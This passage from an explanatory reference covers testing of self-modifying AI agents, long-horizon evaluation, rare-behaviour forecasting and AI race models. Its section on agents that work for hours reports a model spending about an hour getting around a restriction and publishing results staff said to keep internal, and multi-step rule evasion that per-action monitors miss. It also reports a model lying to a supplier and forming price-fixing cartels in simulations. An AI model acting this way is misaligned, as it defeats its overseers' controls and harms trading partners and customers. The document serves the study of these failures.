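The first term is progress towards the lowest point and the second is noise. Suppose the sides have a curvature of 1 and the floor has a curvature of 0.01. Cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the bouncing by 92%, with almost all of the reduction coming within 50 steps. But the time needed to halve the remaining distance along the floor rises from about 140 steps to about 1,400, so a 50-step trial would show little of the slowdown.

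Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. A greedy schedule, which chose the best rate for the next step each time, ended with a loss of 63.9. That was worse than the 42.2 reached by the best fixed schedule, which never changed the rate. A schedule planned for all 250 steps ended at 4.25. It kept the rate high for the first 50 steps, while the loss across the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

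The same thing happened with a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers fitted schedules to horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, then trained a network with each. After 20,000 steps, the loss under the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times that under the 20,000-step schedule. The difference in misread digits was smaller, but even the 1,000-step schedule did noticeably worse than the longer ones.

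More computing would not have helped, because Wu and colleagues had deliberately given the search more than anyone would normally use. The search found what worked best in a short trial rather than over a full run. A less thorough search might even have happened on something that worked better over the full run.

In the researchers' simple model, the greedy choice is also the best long-run choice if the steps contain no noise or the valley is equally steep in every direction. The researchers hoped that reducing the noise or evening out the curvature might make short trials trustworthy. But when they removed the noise only from the look-ahead, the program chose rates so high that training became unstable.

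A self-modifying agent could easily face a trade-off between output now and output later. A modification that makes it stop exploring and improve the skills it already has would probably raise its output this week. One that makes it spend time on unfamiliar problems would lower its output now but might raise it a lot next year. An agent that relied on short trials would keep choosing the first kind of modification.

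### Greedy populations

Population-based training also compares networks at short intervals and copies those with the highest scores, so it favors whatever raises the score before the next comparison.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, showed how much this can hurt. They trained a standard image classifier on ImageNet with 50 workers and let the method choose the learning rate. It compared the networks every 2,400 steps, or about two passes through the training pictures. Lowering the rate immediately improves results, so networks with lower rates kept winning and the rate fell almost from the start. A schedule tuned by hand kept it high for 30 passes before the first cut. Networks trained on the hand-tuned schedule classified 76.6% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 71.7% for those trained on the schedule the method chose.

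Their remedy, FIRE PBT, tries to judge where a network is heading as well as how good it is now. It works like this:

1. The workers form several groups. The first is greedy and selects for current accuracy, as before.
2. The other groups prepare networks for the group below them. A worker called an evaluator copies a network from one of these groups and trains the copy with the settings of the group below, which usually means a lower learning rate.
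3. The faster the copy improves from a given level of accuracy, the better the rating of the network it came from.
4. If the copy is clearly overtaking the best network in the group below, that network takes over the copy's weights.

An evaluator is in effect a fork used to estimate how its original would perform later. With 50 workers, the new method found schedules that reached 76.5%, practically the same as the hand-tuned schedule. With 22 workers it reached 76.0%, well above the original method's result with 50. It also learned faster than the original method and ended with better performance in two simulated walking tasks.

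In the run with 50 workers, 18 did nothing but evaluate, so more than a third of the compute went to looking ahead. The whole experiment took about 200 days of processing on one core of a Google chip, compared with about four for training a single network. Someone who already has a good schedule needs only the four days, but that excludes the compute used to find the schedule.

FIRE PBT also assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) consider this a strong assumption and argue that the best way to judge long-term performance is to measure it directly. They divided 32 networks into four groups of eight. They compared the networks within one group every million steps, and those within the other three every 10, 25 and 50 million steps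 respectively.

When a network falls behind one from a slower group, it copies the better network's weights and settings. If the better network is from a faster group, it copies only the weights, which keeps the short-sighted settings of the fast groups out of the slow ones.

The following table gives the scores on five simulated walking and running tasks. "No copying" means 32 networks with random settings that never copy one another.

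| Task | No copying, 50 million steps | Original method, 50 million | No copying, 1 billion | Original method, 1 billion | Several frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

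After 50 million steps, the usual length of a run on most of these tasks, the original copying method was ahead of no copying on three of the five tasks and almost level on a fourth, so a comparison that stopped there would have favored copying. After a billion steps, the copying method was behind on four. On Walker2D it had barely improved in the last 950 million steps, while the networks that never copied had more than doubled their score.

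Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes, the falling learning rate and repeated copying. Copying fills the population with near-identical networks, which then all get stuck on the same solution, such as making a humanoid run on one leg. This can happen even when every network keeps the same fixed settings. A self-modifying agent that replaces its variants with copies of the leader every day would lose variety in the same way.

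Their remedy uses no more networks than the original method, so it needs almost no extra compute. When they ran the original method separately at each of the four intervals, 50 million steps worked best for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah, which nobody could have known in advance. Running several intervals side by side avoids having to choose one, but it requires waiting for the slowest. They did not compare their method directly with FIRE PBT, because FIRE PBT's code isn't public.

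### Users who take months to react

Internet companies run into the same problem when they test changes on people. Their A/B tests, most of which are short, compare a random group of users who see a changed version of the product with users who see the old one.

Google wanted to know what happens when people see more ads, or worse ones. The immediate effect is easy to measure, but users may also slowly learn to ignore ads, and the effect of this learning is small compared with the business's ordinary fluctuations. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate it.

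The first way is to run the test for typically about three months, then show both groups the same thing. Any remaining difference must come from what the users experienced earlier, but no results are available until the end. The second way gives results during the test. Each day, the company shows the changed version to a new random set of users who have almost always seen the old one, and compares them with users who have had the changed version all along. Both sets see the same advertisements that day, so the difference again comes from their history.

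In a short test, more advertisements might appear to bring in more money, but the long-run result was the opposite. Over months, users clicked less if they had seen many poor advertisements and more if they had seen good ones. In 2011 Google changed how it ranks advertisements to account for this, and it cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and business.

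A digital agent could use the second design almost unchanged. It would run one fork with a modification for 60 days and another without it. On day 60 it would give the second fork the modification too, then put both forks in the same situations. With enough pairs to average out luck, any difference between the two groups would show the effect of living with the modification for 60 days.

Even three months may be too short to measure the full effect of a change in advertising. Pandora, a music streaming service, varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners and kept them in the same groups for 21 months. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, found that the effect on listening kept growing for a year and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. At first, 1% more advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by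 the end it reduced listening by 0.07%. A test of a month or two could therefore have underestimated the effect by a factor of three. Each of the nine test groups had about 1.8 million listeners, so a one-month test would have measured the short-term effect very precisely, but adding more listeners would not have brought the estimate closer to the long-term effect.

Goli and colleagues say that many companies run tests for only days or weeks because of limited resources and "pressure for quick results". Many also call a test long-run once it reaches statistical significance, even if users are still adjusting. An agent testing thousands of forks could easily make the same mistake, because almost any difference would become significant within a day.

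Companies can also keep checking changes after they adopt them. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests, keeps a holdout group of users who get none of the changes. Comparing them with everyone else shows the combined effect of many changes over years. A self-modifying agent could likewise keep an unmodified fork running and compare itself with it from time to time. This takes little compute and causes no delay. But by the time the comparison shows harm, the agent has already changed, and it may no longer consider the result harmful.

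### Agents that work for hours

Until recently, AI agents worked on tasks too short for late faults to matter much. These faults matter more now that some models work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, which had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. When staff began to use it, it showed several kinds of unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access until it had better safeguards.

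Much of the trouble came from the model's persistence, since it often kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models usually gave up. In one case it spent about an hour looking for a way around a restriction and then published results that staff had told it to share only internally. A half-hour test would have ended before the model did anything wrong. In other cases each step looked acceptable and only the whole sequence showed that the model was getting around a rule, so a monitor that checked one action at a time could miss it.

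OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. This is closer to a true late fault, since the models obey at first and then become less obedient. Training them to remember instructions improved their behaviour in long runs. OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents and replayed a small set of the situations with a monitor that watches the whole sequence of actions. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. OpenAI gives no rates, so it is hard to say how long a test would have needed to be to catch these problems. It concludes that tests should match the length of real use and that no fixed set of tests will catch everything.

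Outside researchers have tested AI agents on long runs with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business. Each task is simple (ordering stock, setting prices, paying a daily fee), but the agent has to keep going for a very long time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a run took about 2,000 interactions and five to ten hours.

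The first results, from early 2025, varied greatly from run to run. According to a summary by Steel, which keeps a leaderboard of agent benchmarks, the best models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs. An agent might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then get stuck in a loop of increasingly strange behaviour. Agents rarely recovered from these loops. The failures showed no clear link to how full the model's working memory was.

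Newer models do much longer tasks, but a long run can still change their ranking. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, now uses a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In results the company presented at a conference (AI Engineer, 2026), GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Fable 5 only late in the run. A tester who had stopped earlier would have preferred Claude Fable 5. This benchmark takes 2,000 turns, while the others on the company's slides take 175 or fewer.

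The final balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. Andon Labs' June 2026 post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and tried to make a rival dependent on it. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, had largely stopped using such tactics, so one version's good record did not guarantee that the next would behave well.

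Long runs are expensive, so there are few of them. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports each model's score as an average over five runs. Five runs without a breakdown would rule out only breakdown rates above 45%.

### More copies or more time

Vending-Bench shows why it can be hard to tell a late fault from a rare one. If an agent had a one in 2,000 chance of going off course at each turn, however long it had been running, about 63% of 2,000-turn runs would go wrong, but only 8% of 175-turn runs. The longer runs would fail more often because they contain more turns, not because the agent gets worse with age. A tester could find the same fault with many short runs, as long as they recognised the first small slip, such as a misread delivery date, before it grew into something obvious.

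Some faults build up inside a variant as it runs, such as fading memory of its instructions or a slow drift in its values. Running more copies does not help a short trial catch these faults, but faster hardware does, because they depend on how much computation each copy has done.

Some effects build up outside the variant, so faster hardware doesn't make them appear sooner. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust, and they would have taken just as long if the software had run a thousand times faster. If a modification makes an agent slightly less honest, its colleagues may need months to notice and stop trusting it. A simulation can shorten the wait, but only by replacing people with simulated ones, who may not react as people would. Vending-Bench fits a year of business into a much shorter run this way, using simulated customers.

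The ages at which forks fail can help tell these cases apart. If ten forks fail in a 60-day trial, all after day 30, a constant failure rate is very unlikely to be the cause, because it would produce that pattern only about one time in a thousand. But the tester has to run the forks for all 60 days to learn this.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Faults that are merely rare are easier to anticipate. A developer might test a model on 1,000 questions and then release it to users who ask millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that developers can often use a small test to predict what faults will appear over a much larger number of questions, even if the model never misbehaves in the test.

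The method works because a language model's answers are partly random. A model that refuses a dangerous request might still comply once in a million attempts, and for some wordings of the request the probability is much higher. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each question in the test, then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which for the riskiest questions rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

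For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. These are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should then have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. An ordinary pass-or-fail test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly have shown no failures.

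Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, they did so 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which would make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. They also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under thousands of different instructions to the model. When the model had never preferred the bad answer during the test, the forecast of its highest probability of choosing that answer was off by 0.14 on average.

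A factor of ten is a lot, but it is much better than knowing only that 900 tests went well. For a self-trial, the method could reduce the number of situations a tester has to stage by a factor of about 100. But the tester has to know the probability of misbehaviour in each situation. For a fixed short answer, the tester can get this directly from the model's own calculations. For longer behaviour, the tester has to repeat the situation many times from the same saved state, and Jones and colleagues needed 100 to 500 repetitions per question. If each situation takes an agent several hours, the repetitions soon take more work than the method saves.

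They also never forecast more than about a thousandfold increase, because checking a larger forecast would have been too expensive. They think the line would continue further, which is plausible but untested. More seriously, the method assumes that later questions are of the same kind as those in the test. This assumption fails if users adapt to the model's refusals, or if an agent changes as it ages. A forecast from one-day-old forks is therefore much more reliable for a million one-day-old forks than for a single fork on day 60.

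A tester could still use the method to look for slow changes by putting forks saved on days 10, 20 and 30 through the same situations. If the highest probabilities of misbehaviour rise each time, a problem is building up and the trial should continue. Flat probabilities would be mildly reassuring, but they wouldn't rule out a fault that starts suddenly on day 60, just as some learning curves change direction without warning.

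## Models of races and the decision to stop testing

Whether a tester should run a trial for another day depends on what they might learn and what they might lose by waiting. In a race, the main risk is that a rival adopts its own modification first and wins the market they both want.

### When to stop

The following model is an illustration made for this reference. An agent has a modification that looks useful but has a hidden fault with probability *p*₀. If the agent tests it for *T* days and finds nothing, the probability falls to *p*₀ × e^(−*kT*). (In the cost formulas, *k* was the number of variants. Here it is the rate at which tests uncover faults.) Meanwhile a rival may overtake at any time, at a constant rate of *r* per day, so the agent is still ahead after *T* days with probability e^(−*rT*). Adoption is then worth *V* to the agent, minus *L* if the modification turns out to be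 faulty. If the rival has already overtaken, the agent gets nothing. Its expected payoff is

- e^(−*rT*) × (*V* − *p*₀ × e^(−*kT*) × *L*)

Each extra day lowers the expected loss from a fault but also lowers the chance of being first. The payoff is highest if the agent stops testing when the remaining fault probability reaches

- *rV* / (*L* × (*r* + *k*))

Suppose the fault probability starts at 10% and *k* is 0.05 per day, so two weeks of testing halve the probability. Adoption is worth 1 and a fault causes a loss of 20.

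| Average time until the rival overtakes | *r* per day | Days of testing | Fault probability at adoption | Chance of still being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 0.001 | 92 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 50 days | 0.02 | 39 | 1.4% | 46% |
| 10 days | 0.1 | 22 | 3.3% | 11% |

The agent tests for at least about 14 days, however fast its rival is, because until then the expected loss from a fault is greater than the value of adopting the modification. With no rival it would test forever, because the model includes no other loss from waiting.

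More hardware offsets some of the risk that competition adds. If twice as many copies find faults twice as fast, the agent with the 50-day rival tests for 25 days instead of 39, and the probability of a remaining fault falls from 1.4% to 0.8%.

This doesn't work for late faults. Suppose the modification has only one possible fault, which has a 3% chance of being present and appears only on day 60. Against the 50-day rival, adopting at once has an expected payoff of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for waiting 60 days. A 30-day test would be worse than no test, because it would take time and reveal nothing. So an agent that would bear the whole loss may still skip the test if the fault is late and fairly unlikely.

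### When others bear the loss

Rivalry shortens testing, and it can end testing entirely when most of the harm from a faulty agent falls on its users or on bystanders, as it may. If the agent bears only a tenth of the loss, *L* falls from 20 to 2, and the agent does not test at all against the 50-day rival. It expects to gain 0.8 by adopting the modification immediately, while everyone together, including the agent, can expect to lose 1. Against the 1,000-day rival, it would still test for 46 days. It skips testing if the rival would overtake it in less than about 80 days on average.

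Fear of the rival has a similar effect. If the rival's victory would leave the agent worse off by 1, the agent acts as if adoption were worth 2. It then tests for 25 days against the 50-day rival, and the 14-day minimum disappears.

### Rivals that respond to each other

The rival's speed is fixed in the stopping rule, but a real rival may cut its own tests in response. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

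A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the safety levels at which no team could gain by changing its own. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

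For a *μ* of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity, and more knowledge of the teams' capabilities all make disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it cuts safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own. And if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

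When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half. Leaders do use their lead to be safer, as Salamon hoped, but a narrow lead makes them only slightly safer.

Parallel trials could make such a race safer. A team that can test for random faults on many copies at once saves little time by skipping the tests, which is like a higher *μ*. Long trials for faults that appear late have the opposite effect, since skipping them saves a lot of time.

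### Laggards with something to try

A competitor that has fallen behind may take more risks than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a dangerous technology. Each gains knowledge at random over time. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk, so waiting is worthwhile if the other state doesn't win first.

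If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology already works fairly well, the laggard deploys the technology before it is safe. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete just as well with a version it understands. An agent with a promising but untested modification and a rival slightly ahead of it would be in the second laggard's position.

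Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader waits too. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful version, making a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions do lower the total risk, because the states can't become any more reckless.

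Short trials could have this effect because a quick test that removes the obvious faults may make agents confident enough to adopt much more powerful modifications that still have the late faults. But the result depends on the parameter values, and Stafford and colleagues considered only the least dangerous equilibrium when the model had several. Less enmity never increased the risk in that equilibrium.

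### Imitating the winners

Competitors may also copy what has worked for others, without calculating anything. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful. Safe players lose some payoff each round. Unsafe players avoid that loss and develop *s* times as fast, but a setback may wipe out their gains. A third type starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

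In a short race the final prize matters most. If unsafe development is *s* times as fast as safe development, the players as a group do better with everyone safe when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. But imitation spreads safe behaviour only when that probability is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. For *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the population becomes unsafe even though everyone would be better off safe. More competitors per race widen this range.

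In a long race, players earn most of their income along the way, and safe behaviour usually wins. It has a further advantage when customers can identify unsafe players. In the model, a player that is found to be unsafe sells nothing in that round, and unsafe players become rarer as discovery becomes more likely. This supports the reply that a reputation for reliability can make testing worthwhile, if the race lasts long enough for the reputation to matter.

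Han and colleagues also found that players in some long races would have earned more by being less careful, because the risk of a setback was low. This is a fair reason not to test every trivial change for months. But their measure of welfare counts only the players' earnings, so a modification that harms outsiders could look worthwhile.

### Races in the laboratory

These models assume that competitors pursue their interests in simple ways, and experiments can check whether people do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 finished. In each round a player chose Safe, which advanced the company by one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance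 of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers' planned comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no difference. They added the 10% group later, and it contained many more South Africans (67 of 97 people, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group). In a regression that controlled for nationality and other traits, the level of risk had no significant effect. People's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either.

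People in the 90% group had reason to take such risks, because a little risk could greatly raise a player's expected earnings. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe once while the other stays Safe, that player has a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise wins outright, and can expect about 99 units. The other player can do the same, though, and if both choose Unsafe every time, each can expect only about 7.

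The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent had done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the full analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. This effect was statistically significant in one version but not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han planned neither analysis in advance.

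Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would have taken without one. The stopping rule suggests that people would be more reckless if the harm fell on someone else, but the experiment did not test that, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk.

AI agents have now played the same game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran seven language models through the two-player version, with 60 sequences of choices from each, and compared the first five rounds with the human data:

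| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models also varied much less than people in how they played. A computer sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The human players used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. If the competitors in a real race were copies of a few agents, they might nearly all finish their tests or nearly all skip them.

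The wording of the instructions also affected risk-taking. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally took more risks in last place (33% Unsafe) than in the lead (20%). When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, with 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. An owner may therefore be able to get an agent to skip its tests by changing one sentence in its instructions.

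It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models' choices are therefore better evidence of how differently agents can behave than of how any agent would weigh its own survival.

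### Would careless lineages take over?

Even if most agents test carefully, the careless ones may multiply faster. Hanson makes the general argument about selection in *If Uploads Come First*. An upload that earns more than it costs to run can borrow money to copy itself. Wages fall as copies multiply, until only uploads willing to work for very little want to make more. Investors prefer to lend to the uploads most likely to repay, which speeds up the process. Hanson expects that after many generations, the most common values will be those that earn a lineage the most money for buying copies.

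He expects selection to remove "frills" that do not contribute enough to long-term productivity. Testing would survive only if the losses it prevented outweighed its cost. Shulman's worry that competition could force everyone to adopt risky changes is a version of the same argument. Slack prevents this outcome. A careful lineage that owns its hardware outright, with no risk of losing it, can grow slowly and still exist a thousand years later, although its share of the population may shrink. If it has to outbid rivals for hardware every month, the cost of testing could put it out of business.

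But selection needn't favour every form of recklessness. Hanson expects it to favour uploads that are willing to copy themselves for a venture that will probably fail, and that see the copy's end as not much worse than forgetting a party they were drunk at. A lineage with this attitude would have plenty of volunteers for trials. Hanson adds in a footnote that selection seems to favour roughly logarithmic values for the returns from short, independent periods. On a logarithmic scale, doubling one's wealth is as good as halving it is bad, and losing everything is infinitely bad. A lineage with such values would risk single copies freely but never all of them on one untested change, so it would have good reason to run trials on forks.

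Reckless lineages also destroy themselves. Suppose that in each period a careful lineage grows by 50%, while a reckless one doubles but has a 10% chance of dying out. A reckless lineage then has only a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 periods. If ten started, there is a 95% chance that all are gone by then. If a thousand started, about five probably remain, each 1.8 million times the size of a careful lineage that started at the same size. In this example, careful lineages are safe from being outgrown in the long run, however many rivals they have, only if each reckless lineage has more than a 25% chance of dying out in each period.

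The argument that recklessness is self-defeating is strongest when competitors are few or tend to fail together. Reckless lineages might well fail together, because they would probably adopt the same popular modifications and share the same faults that appear late. The argument fails completely if their disasters also kill the careful lineages.

Customers and lenders could penalize carelessness. Hanson thinks that large families of similar copies would find it easier to build a reputation, and that lenders could refuse to lend to an upload if any copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. The law could also hold every copy responsible for the acts of any one of them, with insurance to spread the cost. Measures like these raise *L* in the stopping rule. An agent that does no testing when it bears a tenth of the loss would test for 39 days if it bore all of it. Reputation and liability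 work less well for faults that appear late, because the careless lineage may have taken over the market before anyone notices the harm.

### Agreements between rivals

Competitors that would all prefer longer tests could agree to run them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that each decide how much of their computing to spend on making their systems more capable. Safety research continues in the meantime, so a slower race leaves more time for it to reduce the danger. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for the three companies together, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

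These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The model separates two reasons for hurrying. Each company wants to win the prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If the contest for the prize is removed first, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule closes. That share depends on which reason is removed first, because the two reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe in the race starts at 25%.

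The stopping rule gives a similar result. An agent that bears a third of the loss and faces the 50-day rival tests for 17 days. It tests for 39 days if it bears the whole loss, and for about 70 days if it still bears a third but faces the 1,000-day rival.

If one company slows down, this achieves much less than a rule that slows them all, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a limited effect. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, five times the usual share in the model, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only from 75% to 54%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026, which requires safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

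An agreement is easier to keep if both sides gain from keeping it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, and finds that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself. Sharing works even better in Gan's model. If all companies published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. (In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams learn how capable their rivals are without gaining any of that capability.) Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

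Agents that test modifications on their forks could share the results. If one agent ran a fork for 60 days and found a fault that appeared late in the trial, its rivals could avoid the modification without waiting 60 days themselves. But they would have to trust the report, because a competitor could invent a fault to deter others from making a useful change, and checking the claim would take another 60 days at the same speed.

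## What competition did to checking in science, medicine and bacteria

Protein researchers face the stopping rule's choice on nearly every project. They can publish now, or keep improving the result and risk that a rival publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured their choices using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of proteins' three-dimensional shapes. The archive records when a team took its measurements and when it submitted the finished structure, and it scores every structure by the same standards.

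To find a protein's shape, a team grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a model until it fits the data. Spending longer can produce better crystals and a better fit. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: how fine the detail in the data is, how well the model predicts data the team held back from the fitting, and how many angles in the model's backbone are unrealistic. The archive calculates or checks all three, so authors can't inflate them.

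### Which structures attract rivals

Nobody recorded how much competition each team expected, so Hill and Stein estimated it by predicting how often other papers would cite each structure. They used only facts that researchers knew in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism, and how many papers about the protein already existed. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but projects with higher predictions were more likely to be contested. About 10% of projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations ended in a close race, compared with 6% at the 10th percentile.

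In ordinary laboratories, teams finished the important structures about two and a half months faster, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Adjusting for the size of the protein, in case important proteins are harder to work on, shrank the quality gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared projects led by the same person, to check whether careless researchers prefer important projects. Most of the quality gap remained, although the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

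The best evidence that competition is responsible comes from publicly funded consortia whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to care about being first. If the only problem were that important proteins are harder to work on, the consortia's work on them should have suffered as much as other laboratories' did. The table compares important structures with unimportant ones in each group.

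| Group | Difference in time | Difference in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 lower |
| Consortia | 2 months longer | 0.26 lower |
| Gap between the groups | More than 4 months | 0.39 |

Hill and Stein attribute only the gap between the groups to competition, which probably underestimates its effect if the consortia also raced a little. The times cover only the work after the X-ray measurements, so they don't include any haste in growing the crystals.

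A separate comparison, between human proteins and those of other species, gives a similar result. Human proteins attract more rivals because they matter for medicine, and they are, if anything, slightly simpler. The extra competition is associated with about two months less work and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality. This is an effect of competition only if human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason.

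### What researchers say they would skip

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They randomly told some that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and the others that almost certainly no one was. Those told of a rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. But the first group's score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, was only 3.4% lower. The difference was larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

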